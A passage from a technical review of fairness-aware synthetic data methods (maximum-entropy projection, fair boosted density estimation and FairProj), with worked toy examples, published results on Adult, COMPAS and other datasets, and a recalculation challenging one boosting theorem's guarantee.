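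minimise Σᵢ p(i) ln( p(i) / q(i) ) subject to Σᵢ p(i) gₖ(i) = bₖ for every k, and Σᵢ p(i) = 1.

These constraints are linear, because each one only multiplies the probabilities by fixed numbers and adds them up. Lagrange's method gives every constraint a multiplier, λₖ for the averages and μ for the total, and sets the derivative with respect to each p(i) to zero:

ln( p(i) / q(i) ) + 1 − Σₖ λₖ gₖ(i) − μ = 0.

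Solving for p(i) turns the sum of multipliers into a product of exponential factors, one for each constraint:

p(i) = q(i) exp( Σₖ λₖ gₖ(i) ) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σᵢ q(i) exp( Σₖ λₖ gₖ(i) ).

This operation is called exponential tilting. To check that it gives the minimum, take any other distribution r that meets the constraints. The average of ln(p/q) under r is Σₖ λₖbₖ − ln Z, which depends only on the required averages and so is the same as under p. Therefore

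KL(r‖q) = KL(r‖p) + KL(p‖q).

The term KL(r‖p) is positive unless r equals p, so every other candidate is further from q.

The AdaBoost update is one such projection. Its new weights are the closest to the old ones among all weights that give the latest weak learner a weighted error of exactly one half.

The remaining task is to find the multipliers. They minimise the dual function

ln Z(λ) − Σₖ λₖ bₖ.

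The dual function's slope in the direction of λₖ is the current average of gₖ minus the required one, so the function is flat exactly when every average is right. It is also convex, so an algorithm can minimize it by moving downhill. The dual has one variable per constraint, however large the domain is. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, there are about a billion possible records but only 30 averages, so there are only 30 multipliers.

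Constraints with some tolerance work similarly. In their work on projected boosting, Asiaee and Aryan require some averages to lie between −ε and ε. The weights are still exponential, and the dual gains a penalty of ε times the sum of the multipliers' absolute values.

### The fair prior and the required averages

If q is uniform, the nearest distribution is the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, among those with the required averages, which is why the method is called "maximum entropy". Celis and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with a fair reference distribution, which they call the prior.

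They build it from a variant of reweighing that omits the group's share, P(a), from the numerator of the weight. At its strictest setting, this makes the groups equal in size as well as in base rate. They then mix the reweighted data with the uniform distribution:

prior = C × uniform + (1 − C) × reweighted data.

The uniform part gives every possible record some probability and is itself perfectly fair. Celis and colleagues set C to 0.5 in their main experiments and call this choice arbitrary.

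The user also supplies a required average for each attribute. Celis and colleagues test the averages of the reweighted data and, separately, the averages of the original data with each group's share changed to one half. The method then finds the distribution with the required averages that is nearest to the prior.

The table applies the method to the toy population, using the second list. Half of the people must belong to B, 39% must have a savings account and 41% must have repaid.

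| Group, account, label | Original data | Reweighted data | Fair prior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, account, repaid | 0.280 | 0.164 | 0.145 | 0.128 |
| A, no account, repaid | 0.070 | 0.041 | 0.083 | 0.076 |
| A, account, defaulted | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.092 | 0.097 |
| A, no account, defaulted | 0.280 | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.198 |
| B, account, repaid | 0.020 | 0.068 | 0.097 | 0.085 |
| B, no account, repaid | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.131 | 0.120 |
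| B, account, defaulted | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| B, no account, defaulted | 0.220 | 0.270 | 0.198 | 0.216 |

The prior has too many people who repaid (45.5%) and slightly too many account holders (40.8%). The projection multiplies each record's probability by 0.84 if the loan was repaid, by 0.97 if the person has an account and by 0.996 if the person is in B, and then rescales. The base rates are then 0.409 in A and 0.411 in B, so the statistical rate is 0.997.

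The fairness has to come from the prior, because matching the averages of single attributes cannot produce it. In the original data, the odds of repayment are 1 in A and 0.25 in B. If group and label were the only attributes, a projection that started from the original data would multiply all the positives by one factor and all of B by another, so A's odds would remain four times B's whatever the factors were.

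The method minimises its result's distance from the fair prior, and the distance from the original data is measured only afterwards. In the example, the result is 0.004 nats from the prior but 0.23 nats from the original data, while the reweighted data are closer to the original, at 0.15 nats. If the user chooses the averages of the reweighted data as targets, the reweighted data already meet every requirement, with a statistical rate of 1. The method still returns a different distribution because half of the prior is uniform.

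The projection usually pulls the prior back towards the data, because most of the required averages are computed from the data. But this is a side effect, and a user who wants the fair distribution closest to the data is solving a different problem.

The dual has few variables, but Z(λ) is a sum over the whole domain. Celis and colleagues' main technical contribution is to show that this prior makes the sum easy to compute. The reweighted part has non-zero terms only for records in the dataset, and the uniform part splits into a product with one small factor per attribute. Celis and colleagues also bound the size of the multipliers, provided that no required average is too close to 0 or 1. The running time is therefore polynomial in the number of records and attributes.

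### A guarantee for the data's statistical rate

The required averages fix the group shares, so the representation rate is exact. The statistical rate can drift, because changing the share of account holders, for example, affects the groups differently. Celis and colleagues' Theorem 4.5 limits the drift. If the prior is built for a rate of τ and the groups' required shares have a ratio of at least τ, the result has a statistical rate of at least

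τ − 4δ(1 + τ) / (C + 4δ).

Here δ is the largest change the projection makes to the share of all records that have a given label and group. For τ = 1, which requires groups of equal size, the bound simplifies to (C − 4δ)/(C + 4δ).

In the proof, both groups start with the same share of positives, s. At worst, the projection lowers one group's share by δ and raises the other's by δ, so the ratio of the two shares is (s − δ)/(s + δ). The uniform part of the prior ensures that s is at least C/4, and substituting C/4 for s gives the bound.

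On small COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute, the theorem guarantees a statistical rate of 0.85, and Celis and colleagues observed 0.98. On Adult it guarantees only 0.23, and they observed about 0.97. Solving the formula for δ with these guarantees gives about 0.010 on COMPAS and 0.078 on Adult.

The guarantee is weak on Adult mainly because high incomes are rare. They make up 24% of the data but half of the uniform distribution, so they make up about 37% of the prior. Lowering this to 24% removes about 0.065 from each group's share of positives, even if the projection treats the groups identically. This common change is harmless, but it weakens the guarantee because the theorem allows for the groups' shares moving in opposite directions. The same happens in the toy population, where both groups' shares of positives fall by about 0.023, so the guarantee is 0.69 although the actual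 rate is 0.997.

The theorem also has little practical use as a check, because a user can compute δ only after finding the distribution, and the same group-and-label totals then give the exact statistical rate. Adding one more required average, the share of records that are both positive and in group B, would fix the rate exactly and add only one multiplier.

As with reweighing, fair data do not guarantee fair predictions. In the toy result, the chance of repayment for account holders is 0.57 in A and 0.52 in B. For people without an account, it is 0.28 in A and 0.36 in B. The most accurate classifier is therefore still the savings-account rule.

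### The 2020 experiments on Adult and COMPAS

Celis and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts, built the distributions from four of them and drew 10,000 synthetic records. They trained a decision tree on those records and tested it on the unaltered fifth part. They did this 100 times for each of the five splits. They also tested Calmon and colleagues' method, reweighing, and an older scheme by King and Zeng that only equalises group sizes. These are their published results with sex as the protected attribute, where "SR" is statistical rate.

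| Training data | SR of data | Representation rate | SR of predictions | KL divergence from original | Accuracy | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult** | | | | | | |
| Original | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.80 | – |
| Fair prior alone | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.23 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Maximum entropy, reweighted averages | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 10 |
| Maximum entropy, original averages | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 10 |
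| Calmon and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 62 |
| Reweighing | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Equal group sizes | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| **Small COMPAS** | | | | | | |
| Original | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.66 | – |
| Fair prior alone | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Maximum entropy, reweighted averages | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 2.5 |
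| Maximum entropy, original averages | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 2.6 |
| Calmon and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 25 |
| Reweighing | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Equal group sizes | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

Apart from the prior itself, maximum entropy was the only method that brought both the statistical rate and the representation rate close to 1. Its advantage in the fairness of predictions was smaller. On Adult, it clearly beat reweighing, scoring 0.95 or 0.96 against 0.85, but was about level with Calmon and colleagues' method. On small COMPAS, the differences among the three methods were within the experiment's margin of error.

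Celis and colleagues report that accuracy fell by at most 0.03, though the rounded figures show a loss of 0.04 on Adult with the original averages. Even a loss of 0.03 is large on Adult, because predicting a low income for everyone is right 76% of the time, and the tree trained on the original data was only about four points better. The tree trained on maximum entropy data lost most or all of this advantage. A loss of 0.01 or 0.02 matters much less on small COMPAS, where always predicting the more common label is right only a little over half the time.

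The KL divergences need some caution because they depend on the probability assigned to records missing from the data. Celis and colleagues gave each such record a probability of about 10⁻⁷ to avoid infinite values. If they had chosen 10⁻⁸, a distribution's divergence would have been 0.023 nats higher for every 1% of its weight on missing records. This affects the prior and the maximum entropy distributions most, because they are designed to put weight on those records.

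The 0.22 figure for reweighing on Adult is also hard to explain. The rule moves the data by only about 0.03 nats, and random variation in a sample of 10,000 would add roughly another 0.025. The experiment's implementation probably changed something besides the balance between group and label, so the table is weak evidence that reweighing and maximum entropy move Adult equally far.

The clearest gain was in scale. On the version of COMPAS with 140 billion possible records, maximum entropy took 40 seconds on a 1.8 GHz machine, while Calmon and colleagues' method was infeasible. Accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.63 with sex as the protected attribute, and from 0.66 to 0.63 or 0.64 with race. Although the data were nearly fair, with a statistical rate of at least 0.97, the classifier's predictions were less fair, with a rate of 0.85 to 0.91.

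In further experiments on the small datasets, the statistical rate of the data stayed high for every value of C, but accuracy dropped sharply as C approached 1, the value at which the prior no longer depends on the data. Celis and colleagues suggest a low or intermediate value.

### Real records among the synthetic ones

The exponential tilt acts on each part of the mixture separately, so the result is still a mixture of reweighted data and a tilted uniform distribution. In the uniform part, all attributes, including the label, are independent of each other. A synthetic record is therefore either a copy of a real one or a random combination of attributes. In the toy population, 49% of the result comes from the uniform part. This weakens the link between features and label, which helps explain both the fairer predictions and the lower accuracy.

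It also weakens the privacy advantage that Celis and colleagues claim for their method, which is that it obscures information about individuals. The reweighted part always reproduces a real person's record, while the random part almost never does, because there are 140 billion possible records.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026) use the same projection with formal privacy protection in *Workload-Preserving Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Causal Inference via Maximum-Entropy Calibration*. They add random noise to the required averages so that no single person's record can affect the released values much. Their reference distribution is uniform, comes from public data, or combines noisy totals for single attributes, so it contains no copies of private records. They study treatment effects rather than fairness, and they warn against analysing synthetic records as if they were real. Under strict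 privacy settings, confidence intervals calculated that way contained the true effect at most 35.2% of the time.

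## Boosting a fair distribution towards the data

*Fair Densities via Boosting the Sufficient Statistics of Exponential Families* (Soen, Husain and Nock, 2020; ICML 2023) introduces fair boosted density estimation. This method builds its distribution in rounds, whereas the maximum entropy method finds its distribution in a single projection. Boosting starts from a distribution that is fair but inaccurate. Each round trains a weak learner to distinguish real records from ones drawn from the current distribution, then raises the probability of the records that look real. The distribution moves closer to the data and usually becomes a little less fair. The user sets a budget τ, the lowest acceptable statistical rate, which determines the size of the steps.

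The method combines two older ideas. Cranko and Nock's *Boosted Density Estimation Remastered* (2019) built a density by multiplying a starting density by the exponentiated scores of a series of classifiers. The result is an exponential tilt, as in the maximum entropy method, but boosting learns the quantities in the exponent instead of taking them from a list of attributes. *Integral Privacy for Sampling* (2018) adapted this to privacy by keeping the boosted density inside a set of densities that are hard to tell apart. This constraint limits how well the density can approximate the data, and a fairness budget has a similar effect.

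### A fair starting distribution

The starting distribution gives every group the same share. It also raises any low base rate to at least sr₀ times the highest one, where sr₀ is a starting statistical rate above τ that the user chooses.

In the toy population, setting sr₀ to 1 raises B's base rate from 0.2 to 0.5 and leaves A's at 0.5. Each of the four combinations of group and label then has probability 0.25. The KL divergence is 0.140 nats when calculated as Soen and colleagues do, with the data first and the new distribution second. Celis and colleagues use the opposite order, so readers can't compare the two papers' figures directly.

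By the chain rule, the total KL divergence splits into 0.082 nats from equalising the group sizes and 0.058 nats from raising B's base rate. A user could instead lower A's base rate to 0.2, but this would put the starting distribution 0.238 nats from the data, because it changes the labels of a much larger group.

For discrete features, the starting distribution keeps their observed frequencies within each combination of group and label. It is then a reweighted dataset, like the output of Kamiran and Calders's rule but with different target shares, and the boosting rounds cannot add records missing from the data. For continuous features, the method fits a normal distribution to each combination of group and label, so the starting distribution extends beyond the observed records.

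### Two rounds on the toy population

Each round t has three steps:

1. Train a classifier c on real records and records from the current distribution. It gives each record a score between −C and C, with higher scores for records that look more real.
2. Multiply each record's probability by exp(θc), where θ is the step size.
3. Rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

In symbols, Q_t(z) = Q_{t−1}(z) exp(θ_t c_t(z)) / Z_t, where z is a record and Z_t is the rescaling factor.

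Both of A's combinations are more common in the toy data than in the starting distribution, and both of B's are less common. The most accurate classifier therefore labels everyone in A as real and everyone in B as generated. It correctly labels 70% of the real records and 50% of the generated ones, or 60% overall.

With a budget of 0.8, the first step size is 0.0558/C. The update multiplies A's probabilities by e^0.0558 = 1.057 and B's by 0.946. This cuts the KL divergence from 0.140 to 0.119 nats and lowers the representation rate to 0.894. The statistical rate stays at 1 because the classifier did not use the label.

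The second step is half as large as the first. B's negatives are now slightly rarer in the current distribution than in the data, so the most accurate classifier labels everyone except B's positives as real.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | 0.250 | 0.264 | 0.267 | 0.350 |
| A negative | 0.250 | 0.264 | 0.267 | 0.350 |
| B positive | 0.250 | 0.236 | 0.226 | 0.060 |
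| B negative | 0.250 | 0.236 | 0.239 | 0.240 |
| Statistical rate | 1 | 1 | 0.972 | 0.40 |
| Representation rate | 1 | 0.894 | 0.870 | 0.43 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.140 | 0.119 | 0.110 | 0 |

### Exact and relative steps

Soen and colleagues offer two schedules for the step size. Both depend on λ = ln(sr₀/τ), which is 0.223 for a perfectly fair start and a budget of 0.8:

exact: θ_t = λ / (C × 2^(t+1))
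relative: θ_t = λ / (4Ct).

The first two steps are the same in both schedules. After that, the exact steps keep halving, so their sum never exceeds λ/(2C). The relative steps shrink more slowly, and their sum grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

For the exact steps, Theorem 3.2 guarantees that after any number of rounds the statistical rate is above τ and, if the groups start at equal size, the representation rate is above √(τ/sr₀). With τ = 0.8 and a perfectly fair start (sr₀ = 1), these lower bounds are 0.8 and 0.894.

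Theorem 3.3 covers the relative steps, and its guarantees weaken as the number of rounds, T, grows. If boosting starts from a perfectly fair distribution, the statistical rate stays above τ^(1 + ln T) and the representation rate stays above the square root of that. With a budget of τ = 0.8, the guaranteed bounds after 32 rounds are only 0.37 for the statistical rate and 0.61 for the representation rate.

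### An error in the exact guarantee

The toy population contradicts Theorem 3.2. After two exact steps its representation rate is 0.870, below the promised 0.894.

The mistake is in the last lines of the proof. Lemmas B.1 and B.3 in the paper's appendix give correct lower bounds for any step sizes:

statistical rate ≥ sr₀ exp(−4C Σθ)
representation rate ≥ rr₀ exp(−2C Σθ),

where rr₀ is the representation rate of the start. The first T exact steps add up to λ(1 − 2^(−T))/(2C). Substituting this sum, with a perfectly fair start, gives

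statistical rate ≥ τ^(2(1 − 2^(−T)))
representation rate ≥ τ^(1 − 2^(−T)).

These two formulas come from substituting Soen and colleagues' step sizes into their lemmas, and don't appear in the paper. The formulas match the theorem only when T is 1.

| Rounds | Statistical rate: stated floor | Recalculated | Representation rate: stated floor | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
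| 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.894 | 0.846 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.894 | 0.823 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.894 | 0.800 |

For the statistical rate, the proof replaces the exponent 2(1 − 2^(−T)) with 1. This overstates the lower bound from the second round onward, because the true exponent is then above 1 and raising a number below 1 to a larger exponent makes it smaller. For the representation rate, the final inequality is in the wrong direction, so it doesn't give a lower bound. The theorem has the same wording in an earlier preprint and in the August 2023 revision.

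A more direct argument gives the same floor for the representation rate. Over all rounds, exact steps from a perfectly fair start can change the ratio between two records' probabilities by a factor of at most 1/τ, or 1.25 for a budget of 0.8. The representation rate compares the total probabilities of two groups, so it can fall only as far as τ. The statistical rate compares two base rates, and boosting can push one up and the other down at the same time.

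The lowest possible statistical rate depends on how common the positive label is in the starting distribution. With a perfectly fair start and a budget of 0.8, the rate after many rounds can fall to 0.67 if the base rate is 10%, and to 0.73 if it is 30%, which is roughly the base rate in Adult. If the base rate is 50% or more, the statistical rate cannot fall below 0.8. The stated floor is therefore correct for the toy population, although the proof doesn't establish it.

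Halving every step restores both guarantees, but the distribution then can't move as far towards the data. If the starting distribution is perfectly fair, a user can halve the steps by entering the square root of the intended budget, for example 0.894 to guarantee a statistical rate of 0.8.

### How much closer each round gets

The change in KL divergence has an exact formula. With P for the data, the drop in round t is

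KL(P‖Q_{t−1}) − KL(P‖Q_t) = θ × (average score on real data) − ln(average of exp(θc) under Q_{t−1}).

The first term is large if real records get high scores, and the second, which is subtracted from it, is large if generated records do. In the first toy round, the average score on real data is 0.4C, so the first term is 0.0223. The second is 0.0016, which leaves a drop of 0.0208 nats.

Theorem 3.5 turns this into a guarantee for learners that meet a weak learning assumption. Let γ_P be the average score on real records divided by C, and let γ_Q be the same quantity for generated records with the sign reversed. Both have to be positive. The theorem then says that

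drop ≥ θ_t (γ_P C + Γ),

where Γ grows with γ_Q and shrinks as the scores on generated records become more variable. Γ can be negative, so the guarantee is useful only if the learner is good enough or its scores are steady enough.

The condition on Γ is looser than in earlier work on private sampling by Husain, Balle and colleagues. For scores between −ln 2 and ln 2, their analysis guaranteed progress only if γ_Q was above 1/3. Soen and colleagues allow a smaller γ_Q if the variance of the scores, which can be at most 0.48, is below 0.32.

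A round can also reduce the divergence without meeting the assumption. The first toy classifier did so with γ_P = 0.4 but γ_Q = 0, because the generated records are split evenly between the groups. Giving A's members a score of 0.7C instead of C would satisfy the assumption, with γ_P = 0.19 and γ_Q = 0.15.

As the distribution approaches the data, the two kinds of record become harder to tell apart, so both γ values fall. Later rounds would therefore achieve less even if the steps did not get smaller.

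### A ceiling on total progress

Theorem 3.6 bounds the total reduction in KL divergence over T rounds. With exact steps, the reduction is at most λ(1 − 2^(−T)), which stays below 0.223 nats for a perfectly fair start and a budget of 0.8. It is also at least a fraction of this bound that depends on the quality of the learners. With relative steps, the upper bound is λ(1 + ln T)/2, which reaches 0.50 nats after 32 rounds and keeps growing slowly. Under a strict budget, boosting with exact steps therefore cannot reach some datasets, no matter how many rounds it runs.

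The ceiling is loose, because only a learner that perfectly separates real from generated records could reach it. In the toy population, the starting distribution is only 0.140 nats from the data, so the theorem alone would allow a perfect match, but the limit on individual records rules it out. A's positives are 5.8 times as common as B's in the data, but exact steps can make them at most 1.25 times as common. The closest reachable distribution is still 0.101 nats from the data, so even ideal learners would close only 28% of the distance.

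Soen and colleagues also describe the algorithm as a search within a set of fair distributions, which they call a mollifier, a term from privacy research. The set contains every distribution in which the ratios between groups' positive rates differ from those in the starting distribution by a factor of at most e^ε. If the starting distribution is perfectly fair, these are exactly the distributions with a statistical rate of at least e^(−ε), and choosing ε = ln(1/τ) makes this minimum equal to the budget. The ideal output would be the member closest to the data. For the toy population and a budget of 0.8, that member is 0.022 nats away, or 0.066 if the representation rate must also be at least 0.8. Exact boosting stops at 0.101 or further because it restricts every record's probability, whereas the two fairness measures depend only on the totals for group and label. By the recalculated floor,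 the exact steps may also leave this set, and only a set with twice the ε is guaranteed to contain them.

### Results on COMPAS and Adult

Soen and colleagues tested four variants, combining exact or relative steps with a starting statistical rate of 1.0 or 0.9. All used decision trees as weak learners, a budget of 0.8 and 32 rounds. They split the data into five folds for training and testing, as Celis and colleagues did. To measure the effect on predictions, they trained another decision tree on records sampled from each distribution.

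They compared their method with maximum entropy and with TabFairGAN, a generative adversarial network, in which one part generates records and another learns to tell them from real ones. TabFairGAN adds a separate training phase for fairness. In the table, "SR" is statistical rate and "TPR ratio" is the ratio between the groups' true positive rates. The groups are defined by race in COMPAS and by sex in Adult.

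| Training data | Representation rate | SR of data | KL divergence | SR of predictions | TPR ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS** | | | | | | |
| Original | 0.662 | 0.747 | – | 0.747 | 0.781 | 0.660 |
| Exact, start 1.0 | 0.966 | 0.988 | 0.135 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.641 |
| Exact, start 0.9 | 0.977 | 0.899 | 0.129 | 0.875 | 0.900 | 0.653 |
| Relative, start 1.0 | 0.944 | 0.978 | 0.132 | 0.945 | 0.950 | 0.642 |
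| Relative, start 0.9 | 0.964 | 0.896 | 0.127 | 0.872 | 0.895 | 0.656 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.164 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.648 |
| TabFairGAN | 0.632 | 0.727 | 2.71 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.591 |
| **Adult** | | | | | | |
| Original | 0.496 | 0.360 | – | 0.360 | 0.471 | 0.803 |
| Exact, start 1.0 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.122 | 0.818 | 0.959 | 0.785 |
| Exact, start 0.9 | 0.979 | 0.883 | 0.119 | 0.766 | 0.908 | 0.788 |
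| Relative, start 1.0 | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.113 | 0.793 | 0.935 | 0.787 |
| Relative, start 0.9 | 0.957 | 0.865 | 0.114 | 0.753 | 0.895 | 0.788 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.995 | 0.979 | 0.182 | 0.919 | 0.981 | 0.773 |
| TabFairGAN | 0.516 | 0.862 | 1.68 | 0.823 | 0.867 | 0.781 |

(The paper's appendix gives 0.944 instead of 0.924 for the statistical rate of the relative variant on Adult.)

All four boosted variants kept the statistical rate of the data well above the budget. The variants that started at 0.9 finished near 0.9, so the starting point affected fairness more than the choice of steps did.

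On COMPAS, boosting from a perfectly fair start and maximum entropy did about equally well, with differences in prediction fairness and accuracy smaller than the variation between folds. On Adult, the boosted data were closer to the original and gave more accurate classifiers, but the classifiers from maximum entropy were clearly fairer. The tree trained on the original data was about 4 percentage points more accurate than always predicting a low income. The exact variant that did best on fairness was 2.5 points more accurate than that baseline, and maximum entropy was little more than 1 point more accurate. Three of the four boosted variants produced predictions with a statistical rate below 0.8, even though the rate in their data was above 0.8.

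On Adult, the exact variant with a perfectly fair start made the groups' true positive rates nearly equal, raising their ratio from 0.471 to 0.959, but its statistical rate for predictions was only 0.818. The variant therefore suits a user who cares mainly about equal opportunity much better than one who wants equal rates of positive predictions.

The comparison has no row for the starting distribution or for ordinary reweighing. This is a serious omission because, on discrete data, the starting distribution is itself a reweighted dataset, already fair before boosting. Readers therefore can't tell from the published results how much accuracy the boosting recovered. Based on the totals for sex and label in Adult, a perfectly fair starting distribution is about 0.094 nats from the data, less than any figure in the table. The reported divergences are probably higher because they were measured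 against held-out records, which differ from the training records by chance.

Most of the reduction in divergence comes in the first eight rounds. On Adult, the exact variant with a perfectly fair start had a divergence of 0.122 after both eight and 32 rounds. The relative variant went from 0.118 to 0.113 over the same rounds, while its representation rate dropped from 0.945 to 0.919. Stopping at eight would cut the computing time by three quarters. The full 32 rounds took about 310 seconds on Adult, compared with 2 seconds for maximum entropy and 170 for TabFairGAN.

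TabFairGAN's KL divergences are large partly because Soen and colleagues assign a probability of 10⁻⁹ to records that it never generates. On Adult, its classifier was about as fair and accurate as the exact variant's, even though TabFairGAN's KL divergence from the data was more than ten times as large.

With race as the protected attribute on Adult, TabFairGAN lowered the statistical rate of the data from 0.601 to 0.284. Soen and colleagues attribute this to its settings, which they had not tuned for this case, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-tuned network could do. The exact variant raised the rate to 0.985. Its classifier had a statistical rate of 0.867 and an accuracy of 0.800, 0.003 below the original. Maximum entropy again gave fairer predictions (0.935) with slightly lower accuracy (0.794).

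They also tested clustering, which groups similar records without a classifier. On Adult, the gap between the highest and lowest statistical rates among four clusters fell from 0.43 to between 0.19 and 0.30 with the boosted data. However, the gap for the original data varied by 0.23 between folds, and on COMPAS the boosted data made little difference.

### Police stops in Minneapolis

The method's main advantage over maximum entropy is that it can handle continuous features. Soen and colleagues demonstrated this on 121,965 police stops in Minneapolis, using the location of each stop, whether the person was Black and whether officers searched them. They ran 16 rounds of boosting with small neural networks as weak learners.

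The algorithm can't list every possible location, so it draws records in two stages. It first estimates the total probability of each combination of group and label by averaging the exponential factors over samples from the starting distribution. It then draws a location within a combination using Langevin Monte Carlo, which repeatedly moves a point towards higher probability while adding random noise.

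The exact variant, which starts from a perfectly fair distribution, raised the statistical rate from 0.684 to 0.995 and the representation rate from 0.183 to 0.847. Theorem 3.2 guarantees a representation rate of at least 0.894, and Soen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to numerical error in the sampling.

The recalculated guarantee accounts for it without any numerical error.

| Variant | Observed representation rate | Stated floor | Recalculated floor |
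|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, start 1.0 | 0.846 | 0.894 | 0.800 |
| Exact, start 0.9 | 0.918 | 0.943 | 0.889 |
| Relative, start 1.0 | 0.756 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Relative, start 0.9 | 0.860 | 0.801 | 0.801 |

Both exact variants fall below the theorem's lower bound, while both relative variants stay above theirs, even though all four depend on the same kind of sampling. Numerical error may have affected the results, but it doesn't explain this pattern, and better sampling might not raise the rate to 0.894.

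Accuracy fell more here than on Adult or COMPAS. With the exact variant and a perfectly fair start, it dropped from 0.649 to 0.594, while the statistical rate of the predictions rose from 0.685 to 0.930. The normal distributions in the start may be partly responsible, because a single normal distribution is a crude model of where police stop people in a city. The exact variant that started at 0.9 lost less accuracy, falling to 0.625, but its reported variation is zero for every measure, which suggests a single run.

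### What the trees reveal about bias

When the weak learners are decision trees, a person can read them to see how each round changed the data. Soen and colleagues see this as a way to find sources of unfairness, and suggest that an auditor could decide after each round whether a closer fit is worth the loss of fairness.

They publish one tree in full, from the first round on COMPAS with a perfectly fair start. It compares 4,222 real records with 4,222 generated ones, and its first split is on race. Among white defendants, the next split is on re-arrest:

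| White defendants | Real records | Generated records |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested | 675 | 1,130 |
| Not re-arrested | 1,015 | 958 |
| Re-arrest rate | 40% | 54% |

The tree labels re-arrested white defendants as mostly fake, so the update lowers their probability. Soen and colleagues take this as a sign that moving closer to the data means making non-white reoffenders more common.

The counts also show a problem with the starting distribution. Re-arrest is the positive label for COMPAS here, and the method equalises base rates by raising the lower one. It therefore makes the data "fair" by recording more white defendants as re-arrested, instead of fewer Black defendants. A classifier trained on these data will tend to predict re-arrest for more white people, which is a strange remedy if the concern was that the tool treated Black defendants too harshly. Lowering the higher base rate would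 suit this dataset better, but that option appears only in a footnote.

An auditor should also be careful about calling the splits a discovery, because the first tree mostly detects changes to group sizes and base rates that were deliberately built into the starting distribution. The auditor could predict those splits from the formula for that distribution without training a tree. Later trees might show which other features are linked to the gap, but Soen and colleagues leave a careful study of them to future work.

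An auditor could instead prevent the learner from using the protected attribute. This would probably leave the distribution further from the data, and the trees could still use proxies such as the number of previous offences.

### Failures on sparse data

The discrete method has trouble when most possible records are missing from the data. Soen and colleagues tested it on German Credit and on a Dutch census dataset with 60,420 people but almost 6 million possible records. To give every possible record some probability, they made half of the starting distribution uniform, as Celis and colleagues do with their prior.

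Adding the uniform part brought the boosted distributions closer to the held-out records. On the Dutch data with sex as the protected attribute, the exact variant's KL divergence was 0.94 nats with it and 1.80 without it. The original training data were already 1.72 nats from the held-out data, so most of a large divergence on such a dataset can reflect missing records rather than fairness.

On German Credit, the exact variant with a perfectly fair start raised the statistical rate of predictions by sex from 0.903 to 0.971. Its accuracy was 0.712, compared with 0.690 for a tree trained on the original data. But 70% of the borrowers are good credit risks, so approving everyone would be almost as accurate, and a classifier that does little better than that can easily have near-equal approval rates.

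The Dutch results were much worse for some variants.

| Training data (Dutch census, by sex) | SR of data | SR of predictions | Variation between folds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.523 | 0.464 | 0.022 | 0.827 |
| Exact, start 1.0 | 0.988 | 0.696 | 0.193 | 0.763 |
| Exact, start 0.9 | 0.894 | 0.518 | 0.255 | 0.778 |
| Relative, start 1.0 | 0.971 | 0.628 | 0.139 | 0.770 |
| Relative, start 0.9 | 0.887 | 0.275 | 0.068 | 0.781 |
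| Maximum entropy | 0.961 | 0.496 | 0.020 | 0.814 |

The relative variant with a start of 0.9 produced data with a statistical rate of 0.887, but the classifier trained on that data was less fair and less accurate than one trained on the original data. Soen and colleagues call this a "critical failure" and suggest that a less fair start may not work for sparse datasets. The other variants improved fairness on average, but their results varied so much between folds that a user could not rely on any one run to produce a fair classifier. Maximum entropy gave more consistent results and lost little accuracy, but it barely improved the fairness of the predictions.

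The failing variant's classifier had a statistical rate of 0.508 after eight rounds, slightly better than the original's, but 0.275 after 32. The data's statistical rate barely changed over those rounds, from 0.892 to 0.887, so checking the data alone would not have revealed the drop. Soen and colleagues advise checking the classifier's predictions as well as the data after each round.

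## Projecting the boosting weights onto a fair set

Soen and colleagues boost a distribution first and then train a classifier on it. FairProj, which Asiaee and Aryan introduced in February 2026, boosts the classifier itself. It runs AdaBoost, but in each round projects the weights onto a set of fair weights before training the weak learner. Asiaee and Aryan prove a bound on how much this can slow AdaBoost down, which depends on the fairness cost δ, the square root of half the KL divergence between the fair weights and the ordinary ones.

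### Two sets of weights in each round

A round of FairProj has five steps:

1. Compute AdaBoost's weights q from the ensemble so far, f.
2. Find the fair weights w that are nearest to q, as measured by KL(w‖q).
3. Train a weak learner h on w.
4. Measure the error of h under q, and stop if it is 0.5 or more.
5. Give h AdaBoost's usual coefficient α, again using the error under q, and add αh to f.

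The user defines "fair" by choosing one or more weighted averages that must stay within a slack s of zero. For equal opportunity, Asiaee and Aryan use the total weight of group A's positives minus that of group B's. The nearest fair weights are an exponential tilt of q, so the projection multiplies A's positives by one factor, B's positives by another and all the negatives by a third. If q already satisfies the constraint, w equals q and the round is ordinary AdaBoost.

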